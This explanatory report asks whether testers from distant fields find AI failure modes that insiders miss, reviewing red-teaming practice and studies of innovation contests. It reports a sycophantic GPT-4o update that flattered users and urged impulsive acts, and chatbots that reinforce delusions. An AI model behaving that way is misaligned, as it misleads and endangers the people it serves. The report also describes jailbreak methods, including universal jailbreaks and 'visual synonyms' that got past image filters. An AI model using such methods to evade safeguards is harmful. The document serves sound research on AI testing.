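# Do outsiders from distant fields find AI failure modes that insiders miss?

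## Who is an outsider, and what would it mean for insiders to have missed a failure?

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail so that its developers can study the failure or fix it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do much of this work with their own staff. They also hire contractors, invite academics and open contests to the public, partly in the hope that these people will find failures that staff overlooked. People who share that hope often cite research on innovation contests, especially on InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and where solvers from distant fields have done surprisingly well. It is hard to judge whether the same thing happens with AI failures without first defining "outsider" and "missed".

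The testers are looking for *failure modes*, which are repeatable ways an AI system goes wrong. For example, a chatbot has a failure mode if it invents court cases whenever a user asks about an obscure point of law, whereas a single invented case is one bad output.

### How organisations look for failures

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Security engineers later borrowed the term for teams that attack their own organisation's computers. AI red teams usually write prompts meant to draw out something harmful, false or forbidden. Developers run most of this testing, using employees, outside experts, paid crowds and sometimes other AI models. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice has narrowed, because military red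 teams questioned a whole plan and the assumptions behind it, while AI red teams mostly look for flaws in the model and neglect the people and products around it.

A *bug bounty* is an offer to pay outside people for valid reports of flaws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists what AI companies offered as of July 2025, and the terms varied widely. Anthropic was paying up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model past its safety restrictions across many requests. Google accepted several kinds of attack on its models but excluded jailbreaks, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had no programme. Whoever runs a bounty must also *triage* the incoming reports, sorting them into valid, invalid, duplicate, minor and serious.

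In a *capture the flag* event, players score points by hitting set targets, such as making a model produce a specified kind of bad output. Hacker conferences and research groups run most of these events. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) describe the HackAPrompt contest, where the target was almost always to make a model print "I have been PWNED". They wonder whether this goal influenced the players' strategies. A set target limits what players can discover, because the organiser has already chosen the failure.

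An *alignment prize* is an open contest that pays for ideas, datasets or proofs on the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Nonprofit research groups and their funders usually put up the money. *Broadcast search* is the broader practice of publishing a problem for anyone to try and paying for the solution that works. The organisation that posts the problem is the *seeker*, and the person or team that attempts it is the *solver*. Companies often run such searches through intermediaries like InnoCentive. In those searches, the seeker knows what is wrong and can recognise an answer. A company that asks strangers to find unknown failures cannot state its problem as precisely, which is one reason to be careful when comparing the two.

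### Three kinds of distance

*Organisational distance* means being outside the organisation that built the system, whatever one's field. A machine-learning professor who tests OpenAI's models has only this kind of distance. She has read the same papers as the people whose work she is attacking, and may have trained alongside them. But she is independent, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists among the reasons for outside testing because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. That benefit does not depend on the tester's field. Many open calls seek only organisational distance. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for example, invited researchers from outside the company who already knew the problem through experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

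*Field distance* is how far a person's expertise lies from the field that normally handles the problem. According to *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025), the psychiatrist Østergaard hypothesised in August 2023 that generative AI could reinforce delusions in vulnerable people, and American media later reported such cases. Psychiatry is far from machine learning, but psychiatrists work with delusions. Østergaard is therefore a *solution neighbour*, someone who already works close to the answer even if their field is far from the one that posed the problem. A solution neighbour's success is little evidence for inviting people at random. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) argues for including literary scholars partly on the ground that language is the largest attack surface of language models. If that is right, literary scholars are also solution neighbours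 for attacks made through language, even though their field is far from security.

*Lived expertise* is knowledge that comes from belonging to a group, speaking a language or facing a harm, not from professional training. According to *STAR* (2024), a paper on improving the data that red teams collect, most red teamers in earlier studies identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and most red teaming used English. Risks to everyone else could easily go undetected. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an engineer in South Korea. A chatbot that replies "that's a good question" sounds normal in English but strange in Korean, which a Korean speaker could notice without professional training. But this engineer specialises in language processing, so one person can have lived expertise and no field distance.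 Reporting that "outsiders" took part therefore tells readers very little unless the organiser also says which kind of distance they had.

### Who the insiders are

In a recent study, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of hostile prompts used to test models. All 22 had a computer science background. A few had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

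Their training shaped what they looked for. Twenty treated red teaming as a search problem, aiming to cover a vast space of possible prompts efficiently. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, with the labels for harm settled in advance. Nineteen concentrated on exchanges of one prompt and one reply, although a model that refuses a blunt request may comply over a longer conversation. Those who reused datasets mostly adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. One participant thought red teaming could naturally draw on the humanities and social sciences, whose scholars are "more sensitive to certain ideas" than computer scientists.

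The way the researchers recruited explains some of this uniformity. They found their interviewees through Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two websites where machine-learning people share datasets and papers. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The study is therefore good evidence about who makes public test sets, but much weaker evidence about who sits on company red teams. Most interviewees were insiders to the field but outsiders to the companies whose models they attack.

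For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, including two in pilot interviews, among them company red teamers, contractors and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. Many of the obstacles they described were unrelated to expertise. Eleven said that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before release. One outside expert worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, writing prompts to see whether a government chatbot would reproduce them. A contractor recalled his boss hinting that the testers should let the "blue team", the defenders, win. Few testers drew on research about actual users.

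One person in these interviews said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model lean towards bugs that follow from the training method and end up "less creative". This could plausibly lead insiders to miss failures. But the speaker was a 22-year-old university researcher, not a company employee, and interviews cannot show whether people with such knowledge find fewer failures.

Bringing in experts widens the range of backgrounds, but perhaps less than one might expect. In their essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write that the more than 50 experts OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, which deals with harmful online content. They add that employee red teamers may have little training in language, culture, history, law or ethics, but give no figure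 for how common this is.

The people who attacked language models were at first a more mixed group. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who were attacking them in the winter of 2022–23, when formal red teams for such models barely existed. Their job titles included research scientist, penetration tester, artist, game designer and "inventory at a weed farm". Even then, some of them worked at Microsoft and Google.

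### Four grades of finding

Outsiders can report something new without having found very much. It helps to sort findings into four grades, from the smallest to the largest.

1. **A new bad output.** The tester gets one more harmful reply of a familiar kind. These pile up quickly. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, describe an Anthropic exercise that yielded 38,961 attacks, in which some testers, short of time, kept returning to the same risk area because harmful replies came easily there.
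2. **A new method of causing a known failure.** OpenAI already had defences against sexually explicit pictures from its image generator DALL-E. Red teamers got round them, Ahmad and colleagues report, with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden one.
3. **A new failure mode.** Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model would sometimes, without being asked, answer in an imitation of the user's own voice.
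4. **A new description of what counts as failure.** Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities can combine with a chatbot's habits of flattery and invention to feed delusional thinking. AI researchers knew both habits well. The new part is to treat their effect on a vulnerable person as a failure in its own right.

It can be hard to tell a new method from a new failure mode. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees reported that a model which is safe in any single language may fail when a prompt switches language from phrase to phrase. Someone could call that a new failure mode, a gap in multilingual safety. A workable rule is that if the model produces the same forbidden content as before, the tester has found only a new method. Without this rule, someone counting discoveries could record a hundred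 failure modes from a contest in which a hundred clever prompts all led to the same forbidden output.

### When insiders have missed something

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had been discussing the risk for a while and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the checks before launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

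So the insiders had thought of this failure, but they had not measured it, and they gave too little weight to the colleagues who partly noticed it. An outsider who reported sycophancy that March would have told OpenAI nothing new about what chatbots can do, although the report might still have changed the decision. Ren and colleagues heard a starker example from a contract tester whose team broke into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The testers had found the failure, but management ordered them to stop the attacks.

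When comparing insiders with outsiders, it is most useful to count a failure mode as missed only if no insider had recorded it before an outsider reported it. Failures that insiders knew about and neglected can do just as much damage, but giving testers the power to delay a launch is more likely to fix neglect than recruiting more testers.

### Three records

To tell whether outsiders found failures that insiders missed, we need records from the same event of the testers' backgrounds, how much effort they put in, and what insiders had already found.

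The record of backgrounds has to include the field, employer and any relevant lived expertise of everyone who entered, not just the winners. Suppose that 900 people from distant fields and 100 AI specialists enter a contest, and that the distant group reports nine failure modes and the specialists three. Outsiders would have made three quarters of the discoveries, but only one outsider in 100 would have found something, compared with one specialist in 33 (assuming no one found two).

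Accounting for hours worked can reverse this result again. If each specialist worked for forty hours and each outsider for one, the specialists needed about 1,333 hours per find and the outsiders 100. The total should include the hours of people who found nothing, which organisers have the least reason to publish. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them exercises with human testers. Their appendix sorts only 15 of the 38 by participants' expertise and only nine by duration.

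A record of effort should also include what the testers were told to do, since a tester looking for bomb recipes is unlikely to report that a model flatters users. The same review included an experiment with 45 sets of instructions and 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the target risk both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. The attacker was a language model, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown, but two groups given different instructions make a poor comparison.

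The list of what insiders had already found is the hardest record to get. Companies have reasons to keep it private, because it amounts to a guide to their products' weaknesses. Of the six exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined in 2024, only three led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. Triage records give partial evidence, because a report marked "duplicate" was not new, though the earlier report may have come from another outsider. The list also needs a date, because after a failure becomes public, somebody inside can nearly always remember having discussed it.

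With this list, one can estimate *marginal discovery*, the number of previously unknown failure modes that one more tester is expected to find. In the imaginary contest, suppose the company already knew of all three failure modes that the specialists reported and two of the nine that the outsiders reported. The specialists then added nothing new, while the outsiders added seven failure modes, or roughly one for every 130 people who entered. The next 130 people would probably add less, because the easiest failures tend to be found first.

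## Do solvers from distant fields win innovation contests?

Much of the case for inviting outsiders rests on one study of the contest website InnoCentive. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, found that solvers who placed a problem further outside their own field were somewhat more likely to win the prize for it. The effect was small and statistically borderline, and researchers who later surveyed solvers on the same website did not find it. Most of these solvers were also far from being amateurs.

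### The InnoCentive study

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive. For each one, the firm's scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote a two- or three-page statement that included the criteria a solution had to meet. Prizes averaged about $30,000. Anyone with internet access could register. Solvers worked separately, and the firms judged submissions without knowing who had sent them. More than 14,000 people downloaded at least one full problem statement, and 993 sent in a solution. The firms declared 49 of the problems solved and paid 59 solvers.

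The researchers then surveyed the 993 submitters and got 320 usable responses, 39 of them from winners. Solvers rated how far the problem was from their own field of expertise on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant inside the field, 4 at its boundary and 7 outside it. Nobody checked these self-ratings against degrees or publications, and the winners knew they had won when they gave theirs. Still, the researchers surveyed losers as well as winners and asked how many hours each had worked, which is more than most AI red-teaming exercises publish.

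In the researchers' preferred model, each extra point of distance increased the "odds of creating a winning solution" by 3.3%, with a standard error of 0.017. "Odds" seems to be a slip, because the regression table shows that the 3.3% is a change in probability, measured in percentage points. A 10% chance of winning means odds of one to nine. Raising those odds by 3.3% would lift the chance only to 10.3%, whereas adding 3.3 percentage points would lift it to 13.3%. The table lists a coefficient of 0.087 from a probit model, a type of regression that uses the bell curve to turn a person's characteristics into a probability. Multiplying the coefficient by the height of the curve, which is about 0.39 at the sample averages, gives a change in probability of about 0.034.

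At those averages, the model predicts a 58% chance of winning, although only 12% of the people in the survey had won. The gap comes from a correction for self-selection. Most people who read a problem never submit anything, and the correction is meant to estimate how readers in general would have done if they had entered. For people who did enter, the raw correlation between distance and winning is easier to interpret. It was 0.088, or about 1.6 percentage points for each step on the scale, which is not statistically significant in a sample of 320.

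The same figures imply that winners rated their distance at about 3.3 on average and everyone else at about 2.8. Both averages are below 4, the boundary of the solver's field, so the average winner was working inside their own field, towards its edge.

Even the 3.3 points are uncertain, since the standard error implies a 95% range from roughly zero to 6.6 points. About a tenth of the respondents had also worked in teams, and the survey did not ask about their teammates' fields. When Jeppesen and Lakhani dropped those 36 people, the coefficient fell from 0.087 to 0.080 and the p-value rose from 0.05 to 0.11, above the usual threshold for significance. They attributed the higher p-value to the smaller sample, which is reasonable because the coefficient hardly changed. But a result this sensitive to 36 people needed to be replicated before anyone based policy on it.

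A further problem is that about two thirds of the winners answered the survey, compared with three in ten of the others. Nobody has distance ratings from the people who didn't reply, so we can't directly measure how much this matters. But the study's other main finding allows a rough check. Jeppesen and Lakhani predicted that women would do better than men, because scientific institutions often keep women at the margins and marginal people may see problems differently. In the survey, 22% of the women and 11% of the men had won. Among all 993 submitters, most of whose genders the researchers inferred from their names, the figures were only 8% and 6%. The survey sample exaggerated that gap, and it may have exaggerated the effect of distance as well. The researchers tested for this kind of bias and found none, but with 39 winners their tests could easily have missed it.

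### Far from the problem, close to the answer

Of the solvers who answered, 65% held a PhD and another 19% held some other advanced degree. Those who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, more likely to win. So the people who did well were mostly specialists, some of them in a field other than the problem's official one.

Among winners, 72.5% also said that their submission built partly or fully on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier analysis of the same 166 problems, reports that 55% of winners had drawn on their own previous work and 60% on other people's. Losers gave similar answers, so building on old solutions doesn't explain who won. The answers do show that solvers were mostly applying known methods to problems where people hadn't tried them.

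One firm's toxicologists, for example, could not explain a pathology found in a drug study, and neither could the outside experts they consulted. A scientist with a PhD in protein crystallography solved the problem within weeks, using methods common in her field. She was a solution neighbour because she already knew methods that could solve the problem, even though her field was far from toxicology.

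Jeppesen and Lakhani's historical example fits the same description. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that the solution had to come from astronomy. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock. Harrison was an outsider only if one assumes that the problem belonged to astronomers, though people often tell the story as one of an outsider beating the experts.

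Sometimes the winner came from a field close to the problem. Lakhani and colleagues illustrate the value of varied solvers with a pharmaceutical firm that needed a biomarker, a measurable biological sign, to identify a certain group of patients. The firm's posting drew interest from 739 people in more than 15 fields, and it received 30 very different proposals. The winner was a scientist in Argentina with a background in molecular biology, one of the first fields where one would look for a biomarker. The firm had lacked access to this particular person, which is a matter of organisational distance.

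The firms had usually tried the problems themselves before posting them, in some cases for several years, so problems their own specialists could solve generally did not reach the site. The study therefore compares distant solvers with nearer ones, all of them outside the firm, on problems where the usual approaches had probably already failed. It cannot show that distant people outperform specialists in general. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that a firm that has failed to solve a problem might favour submissions that look unlike its own attempts. About 70% of the problems remained unsolved after the outside solvers had tried them.

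Solvers also chose their own problems, so the data leave out people who read a problem and saw nothing they could use, such as a crystallographer looking at a toxicology problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the benefit of distance rises and then falls, and that they saw only the rise because people who thought they were very far from a problem didn't enter. An organisation that assigned experts to unfamiliar problems at random would have no reason to expect the same result.

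The evidence that a varied crowd helps is better than the evidence that any one person's distance from the field does. Lakhani and colleagues studied which of 132 problems got solved. Solvers had ticked their scientific interests on a list of 56 when they registered. The firm was more likely to find a solution when a problem's submitters had more distinct interests between them. An increase of one standard deviation above the average was associated with a 39% higher probability of a solution. The number of submissions made no significant difference once the model included this variety. Problems that drew more specialised solvers were also more likely to be solved.

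That result has its own weaknesses. A ticked box shows interest rather than expertise, and the average solver ticked about ten. Some problems may attract solvers from many fields because they have many possible solutions, which would also make them easier to solve regardless of who entered. Two of the paper's four authors worked for InnoCentive, although the two academics designed the research and did the analysis. But the result fits the idea behind broadcast search, in which an organisation needs only one person to have the right method and doesn't know in advance what that method is.

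### A second survey on the same site

The closest thing to a replication is Acar and van den Ende (2016), *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*. They surveyed people who had entered InnoCentive's scientific contests between December 2009 and May 2012, asking the same question about distance on the same 1-to-7 scale. About a quarter of the 3,005 people they emailed replied. The analysis covers 230 who had entered contests with a declared winner, 218 of whom had complete enough data for the main model.

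Distance on its own made no measurable difference. The odds ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29), where 1 means no effect. The interval is wide enough to allow a modest advantage, perhaps one as small as Jeppesen and Lakhani's, or a modest disadvantage. The second survey therefore doesn't refute the first, but the most comparable data don't show that distant solvers are more likely to win.

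Different study designs might explain part of the disagreement. Jeppesen and Lakhani included problems that nobody solved, so a solver in their data could lose without anyone else winning. If distant solvers happened to enter more solvable problems, they would look more successful without having beaten anyone from a nearer field. Acar and van den Ende included only contests that someone had won and adjusted for the number of competing submissions.

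The researchers hypothesized that distance would help or hurt depending on how people searched for a solution. They asked each solver how many hours the work had taken, including time spent thinking, reading and talking to others, and how many domains of knowledge the solver had drawn on, from 1 (a single domain) to 7 (a wide variety). When they let the effect of distance depend on both answers, the three-way interaction was significant, with an odds ratio of 0.48 and a p-value of 0.008.

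Distance helped people who worked hard and drew on few domains. Among people who worked just as hard but drew on many, those closer to the field did better. Distance hardly mattered among people who put in little time, because almost none of them won. On this account, a physicist who enters a chemistry contest would do best by spending weeks working out how one technique from physics applies, and a chemist would do best by spending the same weeks reading outside chemistry. Acar and van den Ende think this is because the physicist already has an unusual perspective but needs to understand the problem, while the chemist understands the problem but needs to escape the usual solutions.

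The explanation is plausible, and the researchers predicted the pattern in advance. But three-way interactions are hard to estimate with 218 people, and those found in small samples often don't show up in later studies. All three explanatory measures also come from solvers' own recollections, and people may remember their search as focused because it ended in success. I would want to see the pattern in a fresh sample before using it to choose testers.

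Effort predicted winning much more clearly than distance did. In Acar and van den Ende's model, more hours went with much higher odds of winning, and in the earlier survey winners reported an average of 112 hours of work, against 33 for everyone else. Some of this link may run the other way, since people keep working when a solution looks promising. Even so, a contest organiser who compares outsiders with specialists without considering hours worked leaves out the strongest predictor in either survey.

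### NASA's contests and the opportunists

Some contests require far more than a written solution. *The Opportunists in Innovation Contests* (Vrolijk and Szajnfarber, 2022) studied seven of NASA's Centennial Challenges, which offered between $50,000 and $5.5 million for projects such as sample-collecting robots, 3D-printed habitats for Mars and small satellites that work in deep space. In all, 227 teams took part and 28 won a top prize. The researchers interviewed 60 teams and sorted them in three ways.

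They called a team "local" if it had substantial ties to the space industry and "distant" if it did not. They called a team a "solution neighbour" if it already knew the problem or the technology, whatever its industry, and a "stranger" otherwise. They added their own distinction between *opportunists* and *transactors*. Opportunists treated the contest as a way into something longer-lasting, such as a new product or a foothold in the industry. Transactors had no such plans or did not mention any.

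Vrolijk and Szajnfarber argue that the new distinction predicts success best, because 15 of the 22 winners they interviewed were opportunists, while 12 were distant and eight were solution neighbours. These counts don't show how often each type of solver won, so the table below gives win rates, calculated for this report from their figures.

| Type of team | Winners among teams interviewed | Win rate in the sample | Estimated rate among all 227 teams |
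|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 12 of 30 | 40% | 14% |
| Local | 10 of 30 | 33% | 11% |
| Solution neighbour | 8 of 22 | 36% | 12% |
| Stranger | 14 of 38 | 37% | 12% |
| Opportunist | 15 of 32 | 47% | 18% |
| Transactor | 7 of 28 | 25% | 7% |

The sample rates are much too high because the researchers interviewed 22 of the 28 winners but only 38 of the 199 other teams. The last column corrects for this, assuming that the interviewed winners were typical of all winners and the interviewed losers were typical of all losers.

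Distant teams did slightly better than local ones, but the gap amounts to two teams. Solution neighbours and strangers did equally well, which doesn't fit the view that closeness to the answer is what counts. The sorting may have hidden a difference, though, because the researchers counted a team as a stranger if it hadn't commented on its familiarity with the problem. Opportunists won almost twice as often as transactors, but even that gap is inconclusive, with a p-value of about 0.08 on a simple chi-squared test.

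A team can also be distant by industry but close by task. One team in the habitat contest was a start-up that 3D-printed wall panels for architects. It came from construction rather than the space industry, but its daily work was close to the contest's task of printing buildings. A map of industries would not show that closeness.

Opportunists may win because they put more into the contest. Some of these teams raised money, formed companies and hired staff. One habitat team hired a 3D printing specialist specifically for the competition, according to that specialist. This commitment resembles the long hours of InnoCentive's winners, and it may explain the opportunists' success better than their ambition does. A team that was already doing well may also have been more willing to talk about its future in an interview.

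The two types responded to different rewards. Both mentioned prize money, but only opportunists mentioned three in-kind (non-cash) incentives: meeting NASA's experts, gaining their recognition, and using the agency's facilities and services. Only opportunists mentioned that the contest's deadlines helped them organise their work. One satellite team was attracted mainly by a ride to lunar orbit on NASA's new rocket, which it thought was worth far more than the prize money. However, these findings come from only a handful of teams. Four mentioned facilities and services, and eight mentioned recognition from space experts.

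Vrolijk and Szajnfarber point out that NASA may attract unusually many opportunists because it has given contracts to earlier winners. They also studied only large, complex contests, and they suggest that distance or familiarity might predict winners better in simpler ones. Most AI red-teaming contests are simpler in that a player needs little more than a computer.

### Who enters an open contest

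The people who enter an open contest are not a random sample of the public. US agencies have rarely been able to study who enters, because a federal paperwork law led most of them to collect data only on winners. *Does Open Innovation Open Doors for Underrepresented Groups* (Topcu, Zhang and Szajnfarber, 2023) covers the whole field of entrants, using records from a series of contests on Freelancer.com to design a robotic arm for NASA. Of the 9,215 registrants, 85 produced what the researchers called quality solutions, which were detailed enough to be useful to the agency.

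The most common kind of registrant was a man aged 25 to 34 from South Asia, with a bachelor's degree and less than five years' experience. The most common kind of NASA employee was also a man with a bachelor's degree, but he was aged 55 to 64 and had more than 30 years' experience. So the contest reached people NASA would not normally employ. About a fifth of the quality solvers had no education beyond high school, in contrast to the PhDs on InnoCentive. Quality solvers had typically worked in two fields, while the typical registrant had worked in one.

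Women make up about a quarter of NASA's workforce, but they were a smaller share of the contest's registrants and less than 15% of its quality solvers. Jeppesen and Lakhani also found that women were less likely to submit a solution after reading a problem. An open call may therefore bring in people from other fields while losing women, who are outsiders in a different sense.

Distant solvers may also cost more to recruit. In an abstract for a 2016 conference, Ihl, Kleer and Reerink reported that distant solvers demand higher prizes than solvers close to the problem, and want the right to license their inventions to others. If so, contests with ordinary prizes will tend to attract people who already work in or near the problem's field.

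### Distant ideas without distant people

If the benefit came from distant knowledge alone, insiders could get it by reading more widely. Chan, Dow and Schunn tested something close to this in *Do The Best Design Ideas (Really) Come From Conceptually Distant Sources*, using OpenIDEO, a website where volunteers propose solutions to social and environmental problems. Contributors first post "inspirations", such as case studies or solutions to similar problems, and then post design concepts that cite the inspirations they used. A panel of experts shortlists the most promising concepts.

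The researchers analysed 707 concepts from 12 challenges, of which 110 made the shortlist. They measured the distance between each inspiration and the challenge brief using a topic model, a statistical method that identifies a text's topics from words that tend to occur together. An inspiration was distant if it shared few topics with the brief. In a challenge about electronic waste, an existing scheme to recycle electronics was near, while an observation about the emotional value people attach to possessions was distant. The measure agreed reasonably well with human judgements (correlation of 0.51).

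Concepts that drew on nearer sources did better. A concept's odds of making the shortlist were about 28% lower for each standard deviation increase in the distance of its furthest source, and about 33% lower for each standard deviation increase in the average distance of its sources. These estimates are imprecise, but the direction was the same across all 12 challenges. Concepts that relied on distant sources did about as well as concepts that cited no sources.

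This does not contradict the InnoCentive study, because Chan and colleagues measured the distance of the sources, not of the people using them. They describe the success of outside problem solvers as a relatively robust finding, and suggest that someone who knows the distant field well can skip the laborious step of understanding it. A crystallographer can quickly tell whether crystallography will help, which a toxicologist who has read one article about it probably can't do. On this view, telling a company's red team to look for inspiration in psychiatry would be a poor substitute for asking a psychiatrist, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

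### How the finding grew

Popular accounts describe a much larger effect than the one in the data. Burke (2011), in *How An Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research*, an article for the New York Academy of Sciences, credits Lakhani's studies with showing that winners are most likely to come from "six disciplines removed from the problem". Neither of the InnoCentive papers discussed above contains a count of disciplines. The phrase may come from a misreading of the survey's 1-to-7 scale, whose ends are six points apart. If so, someone mistook solvers' own ratings of how far a problem was outside their field for a count of disciplines, and overlooked that the average winner's rating was close to 3.

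Innocentive says on its website that "70% of our ideas come from fields and industries outside the problem area". The company gives no source, date or method for this figure. Readers can't tell from it whether distance helps without also knowing what share of the entrants were outsiders.

Other versions reported the direction of the difference correctly but left out its size. *Open Innovation*, a magazine article from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, said that the further solvers rated themselves from the field, "the greater their chances of success!" The quoted claim omits that the difference was a few percentage points and that the solvers had chosen their own problems. Lakhani himself used the heading "Unconventional Individuals Win in Innovation Contests" on slides for the US president's science advisers. The abstract of Lakhani and colleagues' early paper described successful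 solvers as working "at the boundary or outside of their fields", although by the later figures, the average winner was inside that boundary.

Burke's article also describes a contest that is closer to the search for unknown failures than InnoCentive's usual contests are. Harvard asked its whole community and InnoCentive's solvers what researchers still need to find out to cure type 1 diabetes. The organisers wanted questions and had no specification for a correct answer. They evaluated 150 submissions and gave prizes to 12 people, including a patient, an undergraduate, a human resources representative and researchers from unrelated fields. Burke does not describe the other entrants, so the article gives no win rate for non-specialists.

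## Why might distance help someone find a flaw?

The contest studies measured who won, but not how the winners thought or what someone closer to the field would have overlooked. The usual explanation for a distant solver's success is that experts get stuck on familiar approaches. There is also a well-known mathematical argument that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. Both ideas have some support, but neither shows that outsiders will find AI failures. A model from software engineering comes closer to showing this, because it concerns the flaws that earlier testers missed.

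### Stuck on the familiar answer

The *Einstellung effect* occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from seeing a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water-jug puzzles. He gave people five puzzles that one method would solve, then two that also had a shorter solution. More than 80% kept using the long method. On another puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five puzzles.

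Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested 34 strong chess players. They showed the players a position and asked for the shortest win, with no time limit. White could win by "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that all good players know, or by a less familiar sequence that took only three moves.

All six grandmasters found the three-move win, as did three of the six international masters and two of the 11 masters. None of the 11 candidate masters, the next rank down, found it. When the researchers moved one piece so that smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had failed found the three-move win.

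To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the altered position to 24 weaker players. Five of the best eight solved it, about the same rate as international masters when smothered mate was on the board. Masters and candidate masters also did about as well as players three standard deviations below them, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win a game. The groups were small, but Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, report similar drops with other positions.

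The players didn't know this was happening. In a follow-up, the researchers tracked the eye movements of a different group of candidate masters. These players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in smothered mate. Other strong players also underestimated the effect. Twelve of them, shown both solutions, guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

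Something similar could easily happen in red teaming. A tester who knows a reliable jailbreak will keep getting harmful replies, and nothing in them would show that the model also fails in other ways. If the chess result carries over, telling the tester to look for something new may not help much, because the candidate masters believed they were already doing that.

However, the chess experiments don't show that outsiders would do better. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the original position to players below candidate master, and all of them missed the three-move win. Average players missed it even when smothered mate was no longer possible. The grandmasters, who had the most expertise, escaped the trap. The researchers also describe an earlier study of bridge in which experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules, but still played better than the novices.

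A player needed enough skill to see the shorter win that the candidate masters missed, and some way of getting past the familiar one. A solution neighbour might have both. For example, a psychiatrist testing a chatbot for its effect on delusions has relevant skill and no favourite jailbreak. A randomly chosen member of the public may also have no favourite jailbreak but lack the skill. Acar and van den Ende cite the Einstellung effect to support their account of insiders, but their survey did not measure fixation.

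### Hong and Page's argument for diverse groups

Hong and Page (2004) give the best-known formal argument in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each "problem solver" was a short program with three jump lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with jumps of 1, 4 and 11 would check the point one step ahead and move there if its value was higher, then do the same for the points four and 11 steps ahead, repeating the cycle until none of its jumps led to a higher value.

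There are 1,320 such solvers. Hong and Page ranked them by their average result when working alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. In each team, the next solver started wherever the last one had got stuck. Over 50 trials, the teams of the best solvers averaged 92.56 and the random teams 94.53. The best solvers tended to share the same jumps, so they got stuck in the same places. With teams of 20, the gap shrank to about one point.

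The individual solvers hardly differed in ability. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing members at random lowered the team's average skill very little. A company that replaced its red team with members of the public would probably lose much more skill.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four assumptions:

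- No solver ever ends up at a worse solution than the one it started from.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

They concluded that under these conditions there is always some group size at which a randomly drawn group beats the best members of a larger pool.

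The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has four possible solutions, two of them tied for second place. One solver gets stuck at either tied solution, and the other two only move between them, so nobody reaches the best one. Ruling out ties fixes this, but the assumptions then already imply that everyone together always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails.

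The proof also depends on allowing copies of the same solver. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best solver. Copies of a program all get stuck in the same place, so the first group does better. No employer chooses between groups like these. Thompson notes that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people probably wouldn't.

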